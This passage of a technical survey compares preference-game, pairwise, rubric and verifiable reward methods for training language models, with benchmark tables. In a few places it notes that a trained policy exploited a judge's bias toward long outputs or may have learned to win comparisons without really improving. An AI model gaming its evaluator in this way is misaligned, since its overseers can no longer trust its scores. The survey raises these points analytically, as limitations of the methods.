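Munos and colleagues first train a preference model on human comparisons. It reads two outputs and returns the probability that a person would prefer the first. The version of Nash-MD for neural networks then repeats three steps:

1. The current policy π writes an output y.
2. An opponent writes y′. The opponent is a blend of the current and starting policies, with probabilities proportional to π^(1−β) · μ^β.
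3. The preference model returns P(y ≻ y′), and the update changes the log-probability of y in proportion to P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y)/μ(y)).

If β is 0, the policy plays against itself. If β is 1, it always plays against the starting policy. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 Large, a Google model of 2023, as the evaluator. The table shows how often each model beat a baseline trained with a reward model:

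| β | Win rate against the baseline (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9 |
| 0.125 | 59.8 |
| 0.25 | 51.9 |
| 0.375 | 56.1 |
| 0.5 | 50.1 |
| 0.625 | 43.6 |
| 0.75 | 28.4 |
| 1 (starting policy) | 14.8 |

Playing only against the starting policy worked worst. The resulting model beat the starting policy 94% of the time but lost to the baseline 85% of the time, which fits the weakness of fixed anchors: the policy soon outgrows them. A small amount of blending did best, although the dip at 0.25 suggests that differences of several points may be due to chance. Pure self-play did no better than ordinary training on a reward model. Munos and colleagues warn against using the table to judge which of the two approaches is better, because they didn't tune each method's settings and the preference model and reward model may differ in quality.

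### Self-Play Preference Optimization

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turned the self-play update into a simple loss function. In each round of their method, SPPO, the current policy writes five outputs for each of about 20,000 prompts. PairRM, a small preference model, estimates the probability that each output beats each of the others. It judges pairs without giving outputs separate scores, so its preferences can be cyclic. The average of these probabilities is an output's estimated win rate, w(y). SPPO keeps the best and worst outputs for each prompt and trains the policy to minimise the average of

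( log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η · (w(y) − 1/2) )²

The formula comes from taking the logarithm of the self-play update and approximating its normalising constant. An output that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability, and others should gain or lose in proportion to how far their win rate is from 1/2. The expected advantage in *Writing-Zero*, 2p(y) − 1, is twice the difference between the win rate and 1/2.

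The main alternative was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of outputs with a Bradley–Terry loss and no separate reward model. Let a and b be the changes in the winner's and the loser's log-probabilities, multiplied by a constant. DPO minimises −log σ(a − b), which depends only on the difference between a and b, so both outputs can become less probable as long as the loser's log-probability falls further. When the winner is certain, SPPO's loss for a single pair is (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)², which pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down.

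Wu and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scored 17.11% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after correction for length. They also tried IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 |
| IPO | 23.78 | 21.08 | 20.06 |
| SPPO | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 |

SPPO kept improving while the others declined. But another team trained the same starting model with three rounds of DPO, using PairRM as judge, and reached 26.39%, which cuts SPPO's lead to about 2 points.

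The game may explain little of that lead. When Wu and colleagues estimated win rates from only the best and worst outputs instead of all five, the final score was almost the same, at 28.26%. PairRM also preferred the third-round IPO model to the third-round SPPO model, although SPPO aims for an equilibrium of PairRM's preferences. They attribute this to PairRM's bias towards long outputs, which IPO exploited more.

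The experiments also differ from the convergence proof, which covers the average of many policies with a small η. They used the latest policy after three rounds and set η to 1,000. With that value, the formula would multiply the probability of an output with a win rate of 0.8 by e^300, far more than a round of training can achieve.

*S-SPPO* (2026) revises the target to account for how similar in meaning the winning and losing outputs are. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the preference game to image generation.

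### What remains of the game in practice

Direct Nash Optimization, which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, also has a convergence proof for an idealised version. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the practical version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. The policy generates several outputs for a prompt, and a stronger model adds one. An annotator model then scores them all, and the policy trains with the DPO loss on pairs whose scores differ enough. The scores stand in for win rates, but because each output gets a single score, this version can't represent the cyclic preferences that motivated the game. Tsai and colleagues describe it as a form of repeated DPO that lacks the theoretical guarantees.

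It still improved the models. Over three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. In separate tests, leaving out the stronger model's outputs was one of three changes that each lowered the score by 6 to 10 points, while varying the number of the policy's own samples from 1 to 7 changed it by at most 2.1. The stronger model's outputs therefore seem to matter more than estimating the win rate from more samples. These are single runs from 2024, and GPT-4o was both the teacher and the final judge.

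Simpler methods have also produced strong results. Tsai and colleagues cite a score of 44.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with SimPO, another pairwise loss that assumes transitive preferences. SPPO reached 38.77% from the same starting model. The comparison wasn't controlled, but it gives no reason to think these models needed a method that handles cycles.

### When an equilibrium is the wrong target

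The theoretical case for an equilibrium is strongest when people disagree. Halpern and colleagues describe a guarantee for a population in which each person has their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and votes according to a Bradley–Terry model. They measure a policy by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the policy's average utility. When people vote almost deterministically, an equilibrium policy has the lowest worst-case ratio that any method can achieve from such votes. Always choosing the output with the highest Bradley–Terry reward can make that ratio at least twice as high.

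If some answers are simply better, mixing is a drawback. Suppose the four outputs with a cycle are again attempts at an open research problem, and C is the best but loses to B because the judge made a mistake. The equilibrium policy writes C only a third of the time, so the user gets a worse attempt two times out of three. This is still a useful hedge compared with a ranking that puts C third. The equilibrium is the same whether the cycle comes from errors or from differences in taste.

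An equilibrium does not necessarily represent disagreement fairly, even when the disagreement is about taste. Munos and colleagues argue that it is fair, using an example with three groups that each care about one comparison: 30% of people prefer B to A, 35% prefer A to C, and 35% prefer C to B. The equilibrium produces A and B 35% of the time each and C 30% of the time. A model that maximised a Bradley–Terry reward would always produce A, and a small change in the groups' sizes could make it always produce B.

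Kim and colleagues show that this smooth behaviour disappears with only two outputs. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, the equilibrium policy always writes A. If 2% of the population switched to B, it would always write B. They propose *population-proportional alignment*, which requires the probability of each output to be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who like it best. The equilibrium policy fails this requirement for any positive fraction, because it can give zero probability to the output that almost half the population prefers.

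Choosing outputs exactly in proportion to these shares would be fair in this sense, but pairwise votes don't always determine the shares. Suppose half the readers rank three stories A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair ties. The same ties appear if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, but now A is nobody's favourite. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares are compatible with the votes and build a policy from those. With two outputs there is no ambiguity, because the votes are the shares.

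Proportional representation gives up the equilibrium's guarantee, because a policy that writes A 51% of the time and B 49% of the time loses narrowly to one that always writes A, winning 49.5% of comparisons. With a 70–30 split it would win 44%. Kim and colleagues add a setting that moves gradually between proportional representation and always choosing the majority's favourite, so the designer has to decide how much weight to give a minority's taste.

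## Comparison with learned reward models and rubric scores

A scalar reward model learns from comparisons before the policy starts training, and then needs only one call per output. Ranking outputs during training takes many more calls, so it is only worth using if it produces a better policy than a scalar model trained on the same preferences would.

### One set of preferences, two reward models

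In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same set of about 40,500 human comparisons. They then used each reward model to train a policy, also based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with GRPO on groups of eight outputs.

The researchers turned the generative model's judgments into rewards in three ways. The baseline compares each output with the policy's greedy output and uses the probability of the winning token as the reward. The all-against-all method counts an output's wins over the other seven in its group. The anchor method counts an output's wins over eight outputs that a fixed reference policy generated in advance. Both counting methods can also take the majority of eight votes on each pair.

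The table shows results for a policy that reasons before answering. Arena-Hard v2 works like AlpacaEval 2.0 but uses difficult user requests. The numbers of calls follow from the group and anchor set sizes.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena-Hard v2 (%) | Calls per group | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | – | – |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 8 | 8.2 |
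| Token probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 8 | 10.5 |
| All-against-all | 38.7 | 9.0 | 28 | 13.2 |
| All-against-all, eight votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 224 | 15.2 |
| Anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 64 | 10.6 |
| Anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 512 | 11.8 |

All-against-all ranking scored 5.5 points higher than the scalar model on AlpacaEval. That result alone would be only moderately strong evidence, because with 805 prompts each score has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points. However, all-against-all ranking led the scalar model by 4.5 to 8.0 points in all six combinations of policy, reward-model size and reasoning setting that the researchers tested. The difference between all-against-all ranking and anchors is too small to interpret.

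The generative reward model trained on people's preferences and their written explanations of them, while the scalar reward model trained only on the preferences. This difference could explain some of the 2.6-point gap between the scalar model and token probabilities. It can't explain the further 2.9-point gap between token probabilities and all-against-all ranking, because both use the same generative model.

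#### Order and margins

Wang and colleagues want rewards to preserve the order of outputs and reflect the gaps in quality between them. Comparing outputs with anchors can capture these gaps better than counting wins within a group. Two outputs of nearly equal quality will usually beat the same anchors and get the same reward, while a much better output will beat several more. This works only while the anchors cover the range of quality that the policy produces. Wang and colleagues, however, attribute the good results to the anchors' stability.

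#### The cost of anchors

Comparing all pairs of m outputs takes m(m − 1)/2 calls, but Wang and colleagues put the number on the order of m · log m and say that using n anchors reduces it to m · n. Even if m · log m were right, it would be 24 calls for a group of eight (with logarithms to base 2), so anchors would save calls only if there were one or two of them.

Comparing every pair in a group of eight responses takes 28 calls. Comparing each response with a set of anchors takes fewer calls only if there are at most three anchors. The main experiments used eight anchors, which takes 64 calls, more than twice as many as comparing all pairs. With groups of 16, eight anchors would still take 128 calls, compared with 120 for all pairs.

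The reported training times don't rise in proportion to the number of judge calls. The anchor method finished 2.6 hours sooner than all-against-all ranking despite making more calls, and using eight votes multiplied the calls by eight but added only one or two hours. The researchers ran the judge in parallel with the policy's updates, which can keep much of the judging time from adding to the total. That doesn't explain why the anchor method finished sooner, so training time is a poor measure of the computation each method needs.

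### Ranking or more computation?

All-against-all ranking used 3.5 times as many calls as token probabilities, so its lead might come from the extra judging. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave the baseline as many calls as the ranking methods. It spent them on repeated comparisons with the same greedy output. These are the AlpacaEval results with 3-billion-parameter reward models:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
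|---|---|
| Token probability, one call per output | 31.4 |
| Same opponent, majority of repeated calls | 32.8 |
| Same opponent, average probability over repeated calls | 30.1 |
| All-against-all | 36.4 |
| Anchors | 35.8 |

Extra calls with majority voting account for 1.4 points of all-against-all ranking's 5.0-point lead. The other 3.6 points come from comparing each output with different opponents. This makes sense because repeating a comparison only makes that one result more reliable, while a new opponent shows how the output compares with something else.

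The test has two weaknesses. All-against-all ranking and anchors need different numbers of calls, so one baseline can't match the number used by both. And averaging the probabilities should preserve more information than a majority vote, yet it scored lower than a single call, which suggests that differences of two or three points can arise by chance.

The researchers left the scalar model out of this test because it returns the same score every time it scores the same response. But a trainer could use the extra computation for a larger scalar model or for several trained separately. In the closest comparison, all-against-all ranking with the 3-billion-parameter generative model scored 36.4, and the 8-billion-parameter scalar model scored 33.2. The smaller model had to write 28 analyses per group, so the two methods didn't use the same amount of computation here either.

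### Moving comparison into the reward model

Another approach uses comparisons to train a better reward model, then makes fewer comparisons while the policy trains. But comparisons aren't always the better training signal. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) notes that in Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, neither learning from preferences nor fitting numerical scores consistently led to better play than the other.

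#### Pairwise-RL: one comparison with a good anchor

In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to answer yes or no to whether one output is better than another. They trained it on about 262,000 human comparisons, each shown in both orders, with a small penalty for answers that changed with the order. On their own test data, its answers matched human preferences 69.5% of the time, compared with 65.8% for a pointwise model. On unfamiliar prompts, the figures were 74.4% and 70.9%.

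Pairwise-RL compares each output with one anchor per prompt. The reward is the probability that the output beats the anchor, averaged over both orders of presenting the pair, and PPO trains the policy on this reward. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the method raised the average score on internal tests to 52.3, from 50.9 with ordinary PPO. Results on public benchmarks were mixed. Instruction following improved from 84.3 to 86.7, while one coding score fell from 47.4 to 45.9.

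The researchers call the anchor the "ground truth", but it is an output sampled from the starting model, not a verified answer. They tested several ways of choosing it on a smaller model:

| Anchor | Average score |
|---|---|
| One random output | 39.2 |
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Better anchors generally led to better policies, but even using the worst of five outputs as the anchor worked better than using a random one. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the inconsistency of random anchors, which may be excellent for one prompt and poor for the next, so the same reward can reflect different levels of quality. This matters more in PPO than in GRPO, which normalises rewards separately for each prompt. The decline beyond a sample size of 30 may come from the pointwise model that chose the anchors, because a larger sample gives it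 more chances to overrate a bad output.

#### IRPM: comparing scores while training the judge

Pairwise-RL still has to judge every output twice during policy training. IRPM, a method by Song and colleagues, avoids comparisons at that stage. It trains a generative model to read one output, write a critique and give a score from 0 to 10. For this training, it uses only pairs in which people have marked the better output.

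The model scores each output in a pair four times. A judgment earns +1 if its score is on the correct side of the other output's average, and −1 if it is on the wrong side. Suppose the preferred output gets 8, 7, 7 and 5, and the other output gets 7, 6, 6 and 5. The other output averages 6, so the preferred output's scores of 8, 7 and 7 earn +1 and its 5 earns −1. The preferred output averages 6.75, so the other output's 7 earns −1 and its remaining scores earn +1. GRPO then reinforces the judgments that earned +1.

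This method rewards only the correct order. When the researchers also rewarded the size of the gap between scores, the model kept widening the gap even after the order was right, and training collapsed.

Song and colleagues trained three types of 32-billion-parameter reward model on the same 21,000 pairs. Averaged over two tests of judging, the scalar model scored 71.6%, IRPM 77.1% and a pairwise generative model, which sees both outputs, 77.7%. IRPM nearly matched the pairwise model while scoring outputs one at a time, so most of the pairwise model's advantage over the scalar model doesn't depend on seeing two outputs together. Writing a critique explains part of IRPM's gain, since an 8-billion-parameter IRPM model lost 2.4 points without one.

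The researchers also measured the cost of using each type of reward model. The pairwise model in this test was RM-R1, an existing design:

| Reward model | Hours to train it | Hours to train the policy | Judging time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 21 | 38 | 133 |
| IRPM | 82 | 47 | 210 |
| Pairwise (RM-R1) | 60 | 108 | 560 |

IRPM took 129 hours in total, compared with 168 for the pairwise model and 59 for the scalar one. Reusing the reward model for several policies would save more time, because the long first stage happens only once.

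Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several reward models and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Training with one IRPM score per output raised accuracy from 47.9% to 54.0%. This was higher than the accuracy with RRM, a pairwise model that used 32 comparisons per group, compared with IRPM's 8 scores. When IRPM also used 32 calls, by averaging four scores for each output, accuracy reached 56.6%, which was higher than with RM-R1.

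This shows that extra calls can be useful without any ranking. Exam questions have correct answers, so the result may not carry over to writing, where no definite criterion guides the scores. The result doesn't contradict the equal-computation test in *RRC*, where the baseline repeated comparisons with one opponent instead of averaging independent scores.

### What a reference output adds

A judge can also consult a good example answer, or reference, while comparing outputs. Testing the same judge with and without a reference gives an estimate of what training loses when none exists. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, using 11 open models as judges. GPT-4o wrote most of the references. The judges matched human preferences 73.7% of the time without a reference and 79.1% with one. Agreement between judges rose from 76.6%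 to 81.4%.

The judges needed instructions on how to use the reference, such as checking facts against it. Adding GPT-4o's answer to an existing prompt without such guidance gave an accuracy of only 74.0%. When the judges wrote their own references for the same prompt, accuracy was 73.3%, so a judge gains little from a reference that contains only what it already knows.

Shi and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model first learned to imitate reference answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. It then judged pairs of its own outputs and trained on those judgments with DPO. On average, the two models scored 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard when they judged with references than when they judged without them.

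The study's abstract reports total gains over imitation alone of 20.2 and 17.1 points, so judging without references still achieved about three quarters of the improvement. A reference from a stronger model is useful but not essential. Since this experiment used DPO on selected pairs, the fraction could differ for GRPO on ranked groups.

With references, the self-judged models did about as well as models trained with ArmoRM, a strong scalar reward model. Without references, they would presumably have scored a few points lower than the ArmoRM-trained models. Comparisons by a small, untrained judge are therefore not necessarily better than scores from a well-trained scalar model.

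### Rubric scores

With a rubric, the judge scores a response item by item against a checklist. For a travel plan, the rubric might give 3 points for staying within budget, 2 for using real train times and 1 for leaving a free afternoon. The judge scores each plan separately, and the reward is the fraction of the 6 points that the plan earns.

Rubrics are a viable alternative to ranking because they need as few as one model call per output and show why each output got its reward. But adding up the points can hide differences between outputs. For example, if a rubric gives a plan 3 points for staying within budget and a total of 3 points for meeting two other criteria, a plan that only stays within budget gets the same score as one that breaks the budget but meets the other two criteria. GRPO would treat the two plans as equal.

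A rubric can also guide comparisons by telling the judge what to look for. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, have the judge compare every pair of outputs on each criterion separately. The method then works as follows:

1. For each criterion, it computes every output's win rate, which gives a table with one row per output and one column per criterion.
2. It gives more weight to criteria on which the outputs' win rates vary widely, and less to criteria whose win rates follow the same pattern as others. It combines these weights with the importance that the rubric assigned in advance.
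3. It builds an ideal profile from the best result on each criterion, and a worst profile in the same way.
4. An output's reward is its distance from the worst profile divided by the sum of its distances from both. An output three times as far from the worst profile as from the ideal gets 0.75.

The second step can give too much weight to noise. If the outputs are equally good on some criterion and the judge picks winners at random, the win rates will still vary. The method rescales each criterion's win rates to run from 0 to 1 before it measures their variation, so noise can count as much as a real difference. Noise also doesn't follow the pattern of the other criteria, which raises its weight further.

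Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards, using the same judge and number of steps. Another model wrote three to five weighted criteria for each prompt. WildBench uses real user requests, and both it and WritingBench score each answer separately, while the other two benchmarks compare answers:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
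| Rubric scores with GRPO | 63.85 | 33.08 | 60.16 | 61.98 | 54.77 |
| Rubric scores with MatrixReward's formula | 72.33 | 36.91 | 60.40 | 61.81 | 57.86 |
| All-against-all ranking from *RRC* | 83.60 | 39.98 | 60.59 | 63.00 | 61.79 |
| MatrixReward | 85.35 | 41.23 | 61.83 | 63.66 | 63.02 |

The second and fourth rows use the same criteria and formula, so the 5.16-point difference between their averages comes from comparing outputs instead of scoring them separately. Converting scores to ranks didn't have this effect. GOPO, which keeps only the order of the rubric scores, averaged 53.53.

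Some of the 5.16 points may come from extra judging, because comparing eight outputs on three to five criteria takes 84 to 140 calls per group. But the average was still 62.23 when the judge compared each pair on all criteria in a single call, which reduces the total to 28 calls per group.

Most of the advantage of comparison appeared on the two benchmarks that also score responses by comparing them. All-against-all ranking led ordinary rubric scores by almost 20 points on AlpacaEval, but by only 0.4 on WildBench and 1.0 on WritingBench. Comparative benchmarks may be more sensitive to small improvements. The policy may also have learned to win comparisons without becoming much better in other ways, especially since the training judge also graded all four benchmarks. In *RRC*, however, all-against-all ranking led the scalar model by 6.8 points on WildBench, so the advantage isn't always limited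 to comparative benchmarks.

MatrixReward's lead over all-against-all ranking is small, and judging each criterion separately helped only with particular formulas for combining the win rates. A plain weighted average of those win rates scored 59.83, below the 61.79 from counting overall wins. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with research reports, a careful way of combining rubric scores did about as well as comparing all pairs.

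### What separate scores do better

Speed is the clearest advantage of scoring outputs separately. In Song and colleagues' measurements, the scalar model judged a step's outputs in about a quarter of the time the pairwise model took. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on image generation, argues that scoring that takes little compute also makes larger groups practical. It trains its reward model partly on pairwise preferences but uses separate scores to train the policy. Separate scores also prevent an output's reward from depending on which other outputs it is compared with.

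Scores are easier to compare across prompts, but only if something fixes their scale. A rubric can do this by describing what each score means, so a trainer can see that a policy handles travel plans better than research reports. Bradley–Terry scores and win rates within a group don't have a fixed scale. IRPM also trains only on comparisons within a prompt, but its instructions to the judge describe five levels of quality.

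Scores are also useful for filtering data. A trainer can discard every output below a threshold or keep the best of a large sample, without comparing the outputs with one another. Xu and colleagues used a pointwise model in this way to choose their anchors, even though their method trains on comparisons. Picking the best of 30 outputs by score takes 30 calls, while comparing all pairs would take 435.

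Finally, a scalar model gives the same output the same score throughout training, so researchers can track the policy's progress by plotting its average score, as they can with fixed anchors.

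## Comparison with verifiable rewards

A policy can win more comparisons without writing better outputs, and on tasks judged by taste, nobody can settle whether its outputs have improved. In mathematics and programming, researchers can test this directly by training one policy on a judge's verdicts and another on a check against known answers, then counting how many new problems each solves.

### A judge in place of the answer key

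*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on two sets of 3,000 maths problems. A simple program can check the answers in one set, but those in the other are too complex for it. The rewards came from one of three sources: math-verify, a rule-based program that tests whether two expressions are equal; a scalar reward model; or a 32-billion-parameter judge that reasons before it marks an output. The judge was trained on 18,774 of the policy's outputs, which GPT-OSS-120B had labelled correct or incorrect.

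The table shows the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions. Before this training, it was 35.2%.

| Reward | Reference answers used | Trained on easily checked problems (%) | Trained on hard-to-check problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | No | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| math-verify | Yes | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| Trained judge | Yes | 40.9 | 43.2 |
| Trained judge | No | 41.2 | 43.4 |

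The judge slightly outperformed the program on easily checked problems. On the others, the program barely improved the policy, while the judge added 8 points.

The judge did equally well without reference answers, probably because it is almost 20 times the size of the policy and can work out many answers itself. References helped a weaker judge. When an untrained copy of Qwen3-1.7B judged the hard-to-check problems, the policy reached 40.7% with references and 38.8% without them. With an untrained 32-billion-parameter judge, it reached 41.2% with references and 41.9% without them.

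Even without references, the trained judge relied on what it had learned from correctness labels. Nobody can supply such labels for an open research problem, and there may be no judge much stronger than the policy.

These results show that a judge can replace verifiable rewards, but they don't show that comparing outputs helps, because the judge in the table scored each output separately. Such pointwise scoring should work well on this kind of task because correctness is a definite criterion. Aggarwal and colleagues also describe listwise rewards and pairwise rewards, the latter using either all pairs or one randomly chosen anchor.

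### RARO: comparison with an expert's answer

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, did test comparisons on checkable problems. In their method, RARO, one language model acts as both the policy and a critic:

1. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. The critic reads this answer next to an expert's and either says which is the expert's or declares a tie.
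3. The critic gets a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer. The policy gets 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer instead. A tie earns each of them a partial reward, which the designer sets in advance.
4. GRPO trains the model on both sets of rewards.

As the policy improves, the critic must learn to detect subtler faults. An initial version of the critic judged one answer at a time, but as the policy approached the expert's level, the critic's judgments became guesses and training became unstable. On maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method reached 41.3% accuracy. Accuracy was 36.9% when the critic judged single answers, 38.6% when it couldn't declare a tie, and 35.9% when it didn't reason first. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points.

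The next table compares RARO with training on a verifiable reward. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a broad collection of maths problems. The last column shows RARO's improvement over the starting model divided by the improvement from the verifiable reward.

| Task and model size | Before (%) | Best baseline without a verifier (%) | RARO (%) | Verifiable reward (%) | Share of gain |
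|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 | 94% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 | 55% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 | 59% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 | 60% |

Comparisons recovered almost all of the gain from verifiable rewards on Countdown, where checking an answer takes only a few sums, but little more than half on DeepMath, where it can require solving the problem from scratch. RARO still beat the best baseline without a verifier by 8.2 points with the largest model.

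The critic also seems to have learned something about correctness, beyond how experts' answers look. After training, Cai and colleagues had the policy write 16 answers to each DeepMath question and let the critic choose one in a knockout tournament that included no expert answers. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6% for the smallest model and from 49.1% to 57.9% for the 3-billion-parameter one. If the critic's choices had been unrelated to correctness, they would not have improved accuracy.

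RARO needs an expert's answer to every training question, so it can't be used on problems that nobody has solved. For most maths problems, a program could simply check the policy's answer against the expert's. RARO is more useful for tasks with good examples but no reliable check, such as poetry. With GPT-5 as the evaluator, the 7-billion-parameter policy's poems beat the experts' poems 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the best baseline. But the critic is rewarded for recognising the expert's answer even when the policy's is better, so RARO trains the policy to match experts rather than surpass them.

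### RiVER: ranking by measured score

Lin and colleagues rank attempts at optimisation problems by measured score, so the ranking contains no judging errors. Their method, RiVER, addresses two difficulties that remain even when the scores are exact.

One problem with averaging raw scores is *scale dominance*, where instances with large scores outweigh the rest. Suppose program A scores 10,400 on a large test instance and program B scores 10,000. On each of nine small instances, A scores 40 and B scores 60. A has the higher average, 1,076 against 1,054, although B is better on nine of the ten instances. Ranking the programs separately on each instance solves this.

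The other is *frequency dominance*, in which several versions of a mediocre strategy together get more reinforcement than the best program. RiVER therefore puts a gap between the best program and the rest. In a group of N programs, the program with rank r on an instance gets

- −1 if it crashes, runs out of time or gives an invalid result
- 1 if it alone ranks first
- clip((N − 1 − r) / (N − 3), 0, 1) − 0.5 otherwise

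In a group of 16 valid programs, the best gets a reward of 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.42, and the rewards keep falling in equal steps to −0.5. Programs with equal scores are each assigned the average of their ranks. If two tie for first place, each gets 0.5, so duplicates of the best program don't each get the top reward.

RiVER's formula reduces frequency dominance but does not eliminate it. Suppose three versions of one strategy rank second to fourth on every instance. With evenly spaced ranks, GRPO would give them a combined advantage of 3.58, compared with 1.63 for the best program. RiVER gives them 1.27, compared with 1 for the best program.

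RiVER averages each program's rewards over ten hidden instances and uses that average as the advantage, without subtracting the group's mean. Unlike ordinary ranking, the method therefore has a minimum standard. If every program in a group fails, each gets −1 and the update makes them all less likely.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B on the 12 contest tasks, with groups of 16. They then measured each model's rating on other contests of the same kind and its accuracy on ordinary programming problems, where a solution either passes the tests or fails. The accuracy figures below are averages over USACO and two versions of LiveCodeBench:

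| Reward | Qwen3 rating | Qwen3 accuracy (%) | GLM rating | GLM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 845 | 48.6 | 805 | 42.8 |
| Raw scores | 903 | 48.7 | 886 | 44.7 |
| Scores normalised on each instance | 935 | 48.2 | 929 | 44.7 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 960 | 48.5 | 931 | 43.9 |
| RiVER | 987 | 51.0 | 962 | 46.2 |

RiVER improved accuracy by 2.4 points for Qwen3 and 3.5 points for GLM, although neither model had trained on problems with known solutions. Training on raw scores improved GLM by 1.9 points, more than half its gain from RiVER. The abstract's claim that raw-score training didn't transfer to ordinary programming problems is therefore true only of Qwen3.

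Evenly spaced ranks improved both contest ratings more than raw scores did, but left Qwen3's accuracy unchanged. A faulty judge can't explain the difference, so unless it is due to chance, it comes from how the ranks were converted into rewards and is evidence for giving the best output extra weight. Repeated knockouts also do this, which may explain some of their benefit in Tournament-GRPO.

### Ranking outputs that get the same mark

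Verifiable rewards can't distinguish between two correct outputs or two incorrect ones. Ranking can add these distinctions while a verifier still determines correctness. In RLRR, for example, correct outputs always rank above incorrect ones.

#### Shorter answers

*Think When You Need* (Yang, Lin and Yu, 2025) compares pairs of outputs to make reasoning more concise. If one output is correct and the other incorrect, the correct one gets +5 and the other −5. If both are correct, the shorter gets +1 and the longer −1. If both are incorrect, each gets 0. An output's reward is its total over all comparisons in the group. If all eight outputs are correct but differ in length, length alone determines the advantages, and GRPO makes the four longest less probable.

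Compared with ordinary training on correctness, this shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's outputs by an average of 30% across five maths benchmarks, from 4,137 tokens to 2,879. Accuracy was 49.8%, against 49.4% with ordinary training. Outputs shrank by 42% on MATH 500, which is relatively easy, but by only 23% on the harder AIME problems, so the model still wrote more when a problem required it.

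The researchers applied the same idea to general requests without known answers, with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. The better of two outputs gets +5 and the worse gets −5. If the better one is also shorter, the rewards become +8 and −8. In a group of four, the best output gets at least 15 even if it is the longest, and the second-best gets at most 11, so brevity never outweighs the judge's choice of the best output.

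On general requests, the models almost completely stopped reasoning before they answered. Against models trained on preferences alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did about equally well, and the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate was about 10 percentage points higher than its loss rate. But the judge that evaluated the answers had also supplied the training rewards. Yang and colleagues used an independent measure to confirm that shorter reasoning did no harm on maths problems, but they had no such measure for general requests, so the models may have lost abilities without the judge detecting it.

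#### Reasoning Arena: judging only when marks are equal

*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou et al.) keeps the verifiable reward for every group that has both correct and incorrect outputs. When all outputs in a group are correct or all are incorrect, a judge compares their reasoning instead. It compares each new output with the best, worst and median of those that arrived earlier, which takes at most 18 comparisons for a group of eight. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the verdicts then gives the rewards.

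The researchers trained Ministral 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, using a 685-billion-parameter judge specialised in mathematics. The table shows the average score on six mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. "Equal groups" are groups where the check gives every output the same mark.

| Reward | Average score | Groups judged | Judge calls per group, averaged over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
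| Check only | 46.3 | 0% | 0 |
| All pairs compared in every group | 51.6 | 100% | 28 |
| Check, with pointwise scores for equal groups | 51.3 | 47% | 3.8 |
| Check, with all pairs compared in equal groups | 53.5 | 45% | 12.5 |
| Check, with three opponents in equal groups | 53.9 | 43% | 7.7 |

Training with comparisons alone produced a better policy than training with the check alone, even though the problems had known answers. This doesn't show that the judge recognised correct answers better than the check did. The check provided no signal when every answer in a group got the same result, while comparisons provided one in every group. The judge is also more than 80 times the size of the policy, so its preferences may have taught the policy how a much stronger model reasons. Training with smaller judges also gave better results than the check alone, but even the smallest judge had 122 billion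 parameters.

Using the check for mixed groups raised the score from 51.6 to 53.5 and more than halved the number of judge calls. For equal groups, comparing all pairs was 2.2 points better than pointwise scoring.

The method also saves computation by generating fewer outputs. When training uses only the check, the policy has to replace every group whose outputs all score the same, so it generated about 908 outputs per step. With three opponents, it generated 455, and each step took 27% less time, even including the judging.

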